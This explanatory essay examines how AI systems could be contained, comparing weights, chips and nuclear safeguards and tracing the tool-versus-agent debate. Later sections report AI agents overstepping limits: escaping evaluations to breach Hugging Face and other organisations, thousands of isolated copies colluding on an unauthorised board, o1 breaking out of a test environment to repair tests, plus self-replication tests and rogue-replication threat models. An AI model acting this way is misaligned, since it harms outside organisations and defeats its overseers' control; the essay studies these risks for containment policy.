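# Containing AI That Can Be Copied: Tools, Agents, Chips and Weights

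## What are the parts of an AI system, and which of them can be copied?

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting who holds it or the technology behind it, where it runs and what it can reach. States have long contained physical things, such as uranium and missile parts, by counting them and controlling who may buy them. That approach only partly fits AI systems. The hardware they run on is expensive and hard to hide, but their capabilities come from a computer file, which anyone with access can copy as easily as a photograph.

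Governments worry most about general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### The weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight or, more loosely, a parameter. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers and sends them through the layers, multiplying by the weights and adding the results. The numbers that come out of the last layer determine the answer. Of two models with the same design, one can answer like an expert while the other produces random text, solely because their weights differ.

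Software sets the weights through training. It shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output was, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science published by the UK government, divides training into stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, and takes several weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The report estimates that the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

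Running a trained model is called inference, and a chatbot does it every time it answers. The weights usually stay fixed during inference. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses this to distinguish the model from the rest of the system, with an exception for models that keep learning after release. A copy has the same weights as the original, so it has the same abilities when run on the same software. Fixed weights also keep the copy useful, because it does not fall behind as the original is used. Developers routinely make copies because a company with millions of users has to load the same weights onto many machines at once.

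The size of the file is easy to work out. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters and store each one as an 8-bit number. Eight bits make one byte, so:

2,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Leading developers mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so 2 trillion is a round figure rather than the size of a particular model. The precision can also vary. A model of that size fills 4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1 terabyte at 4 bits. Moving to fewer bits, called quantization, usually loses some accuracy but needs no new training data. At any of these precisions, a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train fits on a few portable drives, and probably on one.

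### Compute, and what the chips do

Compute, short for computing power, can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they perform. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. GPUs also suit neural networks because they carry out huge numbers of similar calculations at the same time.

The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers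 to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training runs of that size need many chips. Suppose one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the right order of magnitude for a recent data-centre chip. It would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

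Answering a single query, known as inference, takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, and one copy of a model can run on fairly modest equipment, but the total compute needed for inference grows with the number of users. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that inference already used most AI compute, and they cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

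Until about 2024, models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more data. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, as models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. A person who obtains the weights of such a model gets the ability to reason at length, but has to supply the chips for that reasoning. It is unclear how much this slows the spread of capabilities, but it should matter more to somebody who wants to run thousands of copies than to somebody who wants one.

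### Models, products and agents

A model is one component of what the public uses. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* uses the parameters to separate the model from the rest of the system. The weights are part of the model, but the system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation) and the documents the system looks up while answering are not.

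Many of the safeguards on a commercial AI product, such as filters on inputs and outputs and records of who asked for what, are outside the model, so someone who copies the weights doesn't get them. Any caution the developer trained into the weights is copied too, though further training can remove it.

Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. One is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on machines that the developer or its host controls. The developer can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. A model available only through an API is called a closed model. Customers never receive a closed model's weights, but they can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

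A developer can instead publish the weights file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific exchange, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that users can then modify it without restriction. That is true technically, but many open-weight models carry licences that forbid certain uses. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in a 2024 report that such terms can be hard to enforce. Open weights are not quite the same as open-source software, because a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data and the code that produced them.

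NTIA lists three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model for far less than it would cost to train one. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. And the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or stop them. A website can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method with no central server to shut off, because users send pieces of the file to each other. A developer can publish a closed model at any time, but it has no dependable way to withdraw the model afterward.

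These parts can also be arranged into an agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, collected 211 definitions of the word from readers before settling on a short one of his own. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) proposed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program. The model writes a request for an action, such as running the program's tests. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. The model processes the longer conversation and writes its next request, and this continues until the tests pass or some other stopping condition ends the loop. The growing conversation works as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, the scaffolding can give the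 model a tool for writing notes to a file and reading them back.

An agent physically consists of a weights file, some ordinary code and perhaps some notes, and all of it is as easy to copy as the weights alone. Once running, an agent can send emails, edit files and run commands, often with very little supervision, whereas a chatbot gives its answer to a person. Whether one treats an agent as a tool that someone uses or as something that acts therefore affects what there is to contain.

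### Rival and excludable goods

Economists use the terms "rival" and "excludable" to describe how goods such as chips and files differ. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Only one of two people can eat a given apple, but everyone can use calculus, as MIT economist Scott Stern explained in Marketplace's *How Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer redefined economics* (2018). A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A cinema seat is excludable because the staff can turn away anyone without a ticket.

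Chips are both rival and excludable. While one company's training run occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has the chip in their building can disconnect it. Sastry and colleagues point out that this holds even after a break-in. Hackers who get into a data centre may use its chips for a while, but once the owner detects them, it can remove them and regain full use of the chips. Removing hackers does not undo a theft of weights, because they keep a copy of the file even though the owner still has the original.

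Weights are non-rival, and they are excludable only until they are published or a leak spreads widely enough. Before then, the developer can keep others out with passwords, locked rooms and contracts. The same is true of algorithms. Any number of people can use a published method, and the transformer, the network design behind most current models, has been public since 2017. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they once did, which makes newer techniques somewhat excludable, although employees who change jobs can take that knowledge with them.

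Sastry and colleagues rate compute high for excludability, data and trained models medium, and algorithms low. Medium seems a fair average for trained models, but a closely guarded model file is highly excludable, while a published one is hardly excludable at all.

The remaining part is access to a running model. Many people can use the same weights at once, but the host decides who gets access, and the number of people it can serve at once depends on how many chips it has.

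| What a government might control | What it physically is | What a second copy costs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in data centres, with the power and cooling to run them | About as much as the first, since a factory has to make another chip | Cloud companies, large AI developers and some governments |
| Weights | A file, perhaps a few terabytes long, on drives and in the memory of chips | Storage space and transfer time, which come to almost nothing | The developer and its hosts if the model is closed; anyone who has downloaded the file if it is open |
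| Algorithms and know-how | Papers and program code, together with the skill of researchers | Almost nothing for a paper or code; years of training for a skilled person | Companies, universities and individual researchers, and the general public after publication |
| Access to a running model | An account on a service, with the weights on the host's machines | Nothing for the account, but chip time for every use | The host, which grants access and can withdraw it |

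The rows overlap in practice. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips, and most AI chips will run whatever weights their owner loads. Know-how can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Access is perhaps the easiest of the four to withdraw, but a host can only withdraw it while no one else has the weights.

A government that wants to contain a dangerous capability has to work out how to contain something that anyone who has it can copy, and whether to act on the chips or the weights.

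## Does containment mean the same thing for a tool as for an agent?

Containment means something different for an agent than for a tool, because an agent's own actions can cause harm. With a tool, such as a translation program, the main threat is that someone gets hold of it and misuses it, so containing it means limiting who has it. An agent acts on its own to pursue a goal. Even if only the right people have it, it may break into someone else's computer or copy its own weights to a machine that its developer doesn't control, so containing it also means limiting where it runs and what it can reach.

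Writers on AI safety argued about tools and agents for roughly a decade before companies sold agents that could do much. Most were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Their arguments mostly apply to weaker systems too, and recent events are relevant to some of those arguments.

### Tool mode and agent mode

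Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to make the distinction between tools and agents prominent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. One of his reasons was that the institute seemed to take for granted that AGI would be an agent.

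His counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program plans routes far better than a person does, but it has no stake in whether anyone follows them. Karnofsky then described tools and agents as two versions of the same program:

- Both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a set of data, D.
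- A tool then shows the user action A, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.
- An agent carries out action A.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what follows it, they can have the program either act on the result or show it to a person. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its best answers with a score for each and let a person choose.

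Karnofsky expected an AGI in tool mode to make mistakes, such as misreading a question, but saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, since it isn't instructed to bring about a result in the world. He was much more pessimistic about agents. Even if a team built a vastly superhuman agent with goals designed to be good for humanity, and 100 of the best-qualified people checked the argument that it was safe, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

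He also answered some objections he had already heard. One was that a tool might need to act to gather data. He thought it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that its owners could let it skip the human check on a particular step once experience had shown that the step worked. Developers have since given AI systems more autonomy in roughly this gradual way, although commercial pressure has probably influenced the timing as much as experience has.

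Others told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. On this view, even the danger from agents begins with a person who makes the program act on its results instead of reporting them, and a government contains that danger by controlling people.

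### Dangers inside a tool

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that Karnofsky's short description hid most of the difficulty, beginning with the calculation. A program cannot score every possible action because there are far too many, and even Google Maps has to use shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does, but it took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

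A planner for real problems would have to search selectively and perhaps write new software to do it. Its plan would depend on how it searched as well as on the quantity it was meant to maximise. To know whether such a program was safe, people would have to understand its internal workings, which Yudkowsky expected to look much the same in a tool as in an agent.

It is also hard for a tool to display its results in a way that users can understand and check. If a user asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could reward the tool for answers that users understand, but its behaviour would depend on exactly what they reward. A program scored on how good the final outcome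 is may give a false answer that leads the user to a good one, and a program scored on how happy the user ends up may favour answers that persuade people to take drugs.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later offered what is probably the best reply to the worry about manipulation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he accepted that an adviser optimised for results will tend to manipulate its clients' decisions. But developers can have it score each option by what would happen if the client chose it. A plan that sounds awful but would work well then gets a high score, and making it sound better doesn't raise that score. Drexler added that competition may still favour systems whose messages people find appealing. His reply also doesn't solve the protein problem, since a user who can't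 check an honest answer has to take it on trust.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the same Oxford institute, classified tools alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. These categories overlap. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, explains that an oracle could be a simple tool or an agent that can act only through its answers. A pocket calculator, for example, counts as a very narrow oracle.

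An oracle is the easiest of these to confine, or "box", because everything it does passes through one channel. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, summarizes the problems Bostrom still saw with oracles, including misuse and answers that manipulate users into asking easier questions. Even a perfect box restricts only what the system might do by itself, so an oracle's owner could still use its truthful answers to hurt people.

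Bostrom also doubted that tools would remain tools as they improved. A powerful enough search may find plans that nobody intended, including plans that involve gaining resources or avoiding interference. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, gives a simple example. Suppose an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources the owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. In Karnofsky's design, the plan would appear on a screen and a person could refuse it. Safety then depends on people continuing to refuse plans that would save them time and money.

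### Why agents spread

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools because most software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that people interact with directly. A computer moves data around its memory without a person's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. Engineers keep a person in the process when the person's advice is worth the delay, and in most software it isn't.

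Gwern made the economic side of this more exact with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up most of the time. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 10 to check the result. Dropping the check saves a sixth of the total time. If a newer program does the job in 1 minute, checking takes 10 of the 11 minutes, so dropping it gets the work done eleven times as fast. As AI improves, a company therefore gains proportionally more speed by dropping human approval, even if the person works just as fast as before.

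The person may also become less useful, approving a program's suggestions without much judgement. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans, who no longer needed to be grandmasters, mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, Gwern reports, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake their program could exploit, sometimes one as simple as clicking the wrong square.

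Gwern also makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act and just report what it has worked out, as a tool would, and it can do better where actions help. So the best agent should match or beat the best tool. These actions include choosing which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem, so agency can improve even a system whose job is to answer questions. Gwern acknowledges that the argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when actions don't help.

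One reply is that modern language models got most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world, and that the agent is a fairly thin layer on top. This seems to me the right objection to the claim about intelligence, but it doesn't help much with containment. Gwern noted that GPT-3, a 2020 model that OpenAI trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. If prediction alone produces a convincing imitation of an agent, a developer who means to build only a tool can end up building most of an agent as well.

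Drexler, by contrast, expected AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for instance, might have superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but use it only to translate the next document. Some services would help develop new ones, so that together they could eventually perform any task a person can. Agents would be one type of product among many, and developers would have little need for a general agent, even one that could improve itself.

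*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, raises the main objection, which is that powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks are hard to divide. Even writing an essay requires keeping the whole argument in mind. And once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a company has little reason to keep the executive. It may end up with one system that both makes decisions and acts on them, under an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

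The market has since mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern argued it would. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that AI companies try to make their models act as agents because users want it. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if the developer doesn't intend this. But Drexler was also partly right, because today's agents are products, and the same company often sells the same model in a plain chat window.

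### Positions since 2023

The fullest recent statement of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They accept that AI systems will act with some autonomy, but argue that people can stay in control through fairly ordinary engineering, such as monitoring a system, giving it only the access its task requires and building in fail-safes. They expect companies to do this partly because poorly controlled systems are bad for business.

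In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email can read much like a marketing email, and only the sender knows its purpose. They conclude that much of the defence against misuse must come from outside the model, which is part of their case for resilience over nonproliferation.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is far more worried about agents, and would prefer that developers build the "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and accurately report how uncertain its answers are. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to act in it or please people. It could speed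 up research and serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

This proposal is more demanding than Karnofsky's because it aims to keep agency out of the model itself, whereas tool mode was a choice about what the program did with its results. It would reduce the risk that the system escapes or deceives its owners, but it would do less to stop someone with a copy of the weights from connecting the question-answering part to software that acts on the answers, or from training the model further. A highly capable non-agentic AI would therefore still need the kind of containment that applies to tools.

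Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who later led Microsoft's consumer AI business, uses the word "containment" for all of this. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he defines it as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. His measures range from physically isolating a dangerous system to using the supply of advanced chips as a choke point. The broad definition is useful to a politician who wants one word for the goal, but it can make it easy to miss that a measure may achieve only one half of containment. For example, a licence that restricts who may buy a model won't stop an agent from leaving the buyer's network, and a sealed test environment has no effect on a copy that someone downloaded last year.

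The economic literature makes a similar distinction. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled two boundary scenarios for the development of AI. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", agents perform tasks without supervision at least as well as humans and can replicate themselves. RAND was studying the effects on the economy, but replication makes the second scenario very different for containment.

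### What there is to contain

The table sets out how the same weights raise different problems under the two framings.

| | The model as a tool | The model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| How harm starts | A person uses the model to do harm | The system does harm while it carries out a task, perhaps for a well-meaning user |
| Who might make an unwanted copy | A thief, an employee or anyone who can download published weights | Any of those people, or the running system |
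| What containment has to limit | Who holds the weights and who has access to the model | The same, and also where copies run and which networks, accounts and machines they reach |
| What failure looks like | The wrong person has the model | The developer still has the model but has lost control of what it does |

A model can be a tool and an agent on the same day. Suppose a company hosts a model, and a chemist asks it questions in a chat window. The model is a tool, and the company's main concern is whether the chemist is who she claims to be. The company's engineers then connect the model to their code, their email and a command line, and leave it to work overnight. The model is now an agent, with the same weights, and the company also has to worry about which machines it can reach.

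If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer decide whether the model is used as a tool or an agent. Anyone who downloads them can write or borrow the scaffolding for an agent. The company can describe the model as an assistant for answering questions, but it can't make other people use it that way. A government that judges a release by how the company deploys the model will therefore misjudge the risk. It has to consider what other people could make the model do by giving it tools and running it in a loop.

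Some systems fall between tools and agents. Gwern points out that route-planning apps don't drive cars, but so many drivers follow them that the apps reshape traffic. They can cause Braess's paradox, in which each driver takes the route that looks fastest and everyone arrives later. Humans take every action, but the effect is close to what an agent in charge of the roads would produce. Drexler, who had more reason than most to want a firm distinction, wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and warned that a group of services might behave like a risky agent without anyone having planned it.

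He also saw that if N self-driving cars run copies of the same agent and pool their experience, the developer collects a given amount of it in 1/N of the time. Each car also encounters fewer errors. If one car encounters a new kind of error and the developer promptly corrects it in all of them, the chance that any particular car was the one to encounter it is about 1/N, or one in a million for a fleet of a million. This benefit depends on the developer being able to update every copy. Copies outside its control keep the old error, so if the weights have spread widely, someone who learns to exploit it in one copy can probably exploit it in the rest.

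Drexler did not think anyone would keep advanced AI in a box. He expected many developers to have similar systems at about the same time, so there would always be more AI capability outside any one box than inside it. He thought the outside systems would partly help, since people could use some of them to check others. He also counted deciding to build a dangerous agent as misuse, along with misusing a tool. That seems right but incomplete. Someone has to start an agent, so limits on holders still matter, but they don't cover cases where a careful developer's agent does something the developer never asked for.

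### Self-replication tests

Under the agent framing, a running model could make and maintain copies of itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested this possibility in controlled settings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reported that the best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to manage several such tasks together while somebody tried to stop them.

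*RepliBench* (2025), an evaluation suite by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on other machines, and keeping the copy running for a long time. It has 20 families of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. Models did well at renting computers from cloud companies and could extract weights where security was simple. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly.

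Success within ten attempts is a generous standard. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This passes 50% once p is about 6.7%, so a model that fails thirteen times out of fourteen can meet the threshold. That may be good enough for a task the model can retry unnoticed, but much less so if a failed attempt alerts a security team.

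A complete replication also needs every stage to work. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Real chances are not independent, and a model could retry some stages, so this only illustrates how a model can score well on individual stages and still be unlikely to complete them all. With a 90% chance at each stage, it would complete all four about 66% of the time, so the ability to replicate could appear quite suddenly as models improve at the individual stages.

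METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has considered what would happen afterwards. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) described agents that operate outside anyone's control, earn money, acquire computers and spread over many machines. They found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching large numbers, and thought that authorities might struggle to shut them all down once they had dispersed and hidden. Their scenario involves a good deal of guesswork about how much agents could earn and how hard governments would try to stop them. Every running copy would also need chips, so agents could not multiply as easily as files can be copied.

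Any of this can start without an escape, because someone can deliberately launch an agent whose weights have been published or stolen. The *RepliBench* tests of getting the weights out then no longer matter, but the tests of finding money and machines still do. Publishing the weights removes the developer's security as a barrier and leaves only the model's own limitations, which is a reason to run these tests before release.

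### The break-ins of 2026

By the summer of 2026 there was also evidence from outside the test suites. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, and it moved to contain them. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, reporting that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

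On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, the Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents went back to April. Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions an earlier, smaller case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair some broken tests. In that case, and in METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, the model seems to have crossed the boundary because it was in the way of completing its assigned task. This doesn't show that either model had plans of its own, but it is enough to make containment necessary, because an outside organisation suffers the same intrusion whether the agent was trying to escape or to get a good score.

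Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly read these cases as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, and better-configured ones might have contained the models. I think this reading is partly right, and it supports their advice to give systems as little access as possible. But the cases also show that two of the leading developers, with every reason to be careful, did not manage to do that, and that agents running as many copies can cooperate in ways their developer didn't set up. Limits on who may hold a model would have made no difference, because in each case the developer was running it.

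Neither case appears to have involved a model copying its own weights. The accounts describe agents that got into other organisations' systems, which is different from setting up a working copy there. As long as the weights stay on the developer's own machines, the developer can stop the agents by shutting those machines down, even if it can't undo the damage. It couldn't stop a copy running somewhere else that way.

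## Why do the methods that hold weapons and chips fail on software?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, some eighty years after the first test. One reason is that a bomb needs a scarce material made in large plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors can weigh that material, a theft leaves less of it behind, and police who catch the thief can take it back. Advanced chips share most of these properties, but a file of model weights has hardly any.

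### Nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use nuclear material from civilian programmes for weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), each state has to keep accounts of its material, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls these accounts a cornerstone of the system. Inspectors then count and measure the fuel rods and containers of powder and compare the results with the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

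The sum is much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 102 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 8 kg is missing.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the amount at which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

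The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that inspectors time their visits so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections. A state that cheats therefore risks discovery before it has a weapon, and the agency relies on that risk to deter it.

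The IAEA's safeguards have weaknesses too. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg as the significant quantity of plutonium, and Moore calculates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, which it could hardly afford. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide the IAEA's significant quantities by about eight. Measurements at big plants are also inexact. The United States made about 750 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for its military and can't account for a few tonnes of it. Three tonnes of uranium-235 would be 120 significant quantities, though much of the missing uranium may have gone out with the waste.

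Accounts also don't reveal a plant that a state never declared. In the 1990s the agency widened its methods after undeclared material was found in some states that had agreed to full inspections. It can now, for example, test environmental samples for traces of nuclear material. A secret stock also has to come from somewhere, such as a mine, a reactor or an enrichment plant, and each of those gives inspectors another chance to find it.

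### The same properties in chips

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. A chip corresponds roughly to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches the uranium, and a data centre to the enrichment plant.

Chips come from fewer sources than most nuclear equipment does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the circuits. In contrast, each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The data centres that house the chips are also hard to hide. The largest draw more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.

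Officials can count chips and check their specifications. Chips are harder to detect at ports than uranium because they aren't radioactive. But smuggling chips doesn't create more of them. If someone steals a crate, the warehouse is a crate short, and a customs officer who finds the crate can confiscate it.

### What the theft of a file leaves behind

If an intruder copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the original file, so comparing inventories from the start and end of the year would not reveal the theft.

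The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material includes replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, borrowing material from another plant while inspectors visit, and falsifying shipping records. Each of these hides the fact that material is missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so whoever copies it has to hide only the copying, which might show up in a network log or as unusual traffic. The developer has to notice the transfer, because an inventory taken afterwards will show nothing missing.

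A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. Computers can confirm this by comparing the two files' hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly change if even one bit does. The International Atomic Energy Agency had to decide how many kilograms of plutonium count as a significant quantity, but for weights the significant quantity is a single copy, because a thief who has one can make a hundred.

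Recall is perhaps the hardest part. The IAEA stops applying safeguards to nuclear material once it determines that a state has used the material up or diluted it so far that it has no relevant nuclear use. But someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can delete it in front of an inspector, wipe every drive in the building and still have another copy at home. No search can prove that there are no other copies. Courts can order a company to delete a file, and a company with a lot to lose will probably obey, but a court order does little about a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

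### How long copying takes

The 2-trillion-parameter model used earlier as an example fills 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The time it takes to cross a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, is:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

This assumes that the transfer gets the whole connection, the drives at both ends keep up, and nothing limits or interrupts it. Real transfers are slower. At 1 gigabit per second, the same file takes about four and a half hours, and at 100 megabits per second, nearly two days. Even two days is less than the week or so that the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Stolen weights need no such conversion before someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

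A careful thief might copy the weights slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes a little at a time. Copying 2 terabytes over 30 days takes about 6 megabits per second, roughly one high-definition video stream and less than a thousandth of the connection's capacity. When someone removes plutonium gradually, the shortfall in the accounts grows until it is hard to explain as measurement error. Gradual copying produces no shortfall, although a developer that strictly limits what can leave the machines holding its weights may notice even a small stream.

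### One leak or a share of the chips

Controls on chips and controls on weights also fail differently. Suppose a developer lets n organisations, such as cloud companies and government agencies, hold its weights, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance that none of them leaks the weights over t years is 0.98^(n × t).

| Number of holders | Chance of no leak in one year | Chance of no leak in three years |
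|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 67% | 30% |
| 50 | 36% | 5% |

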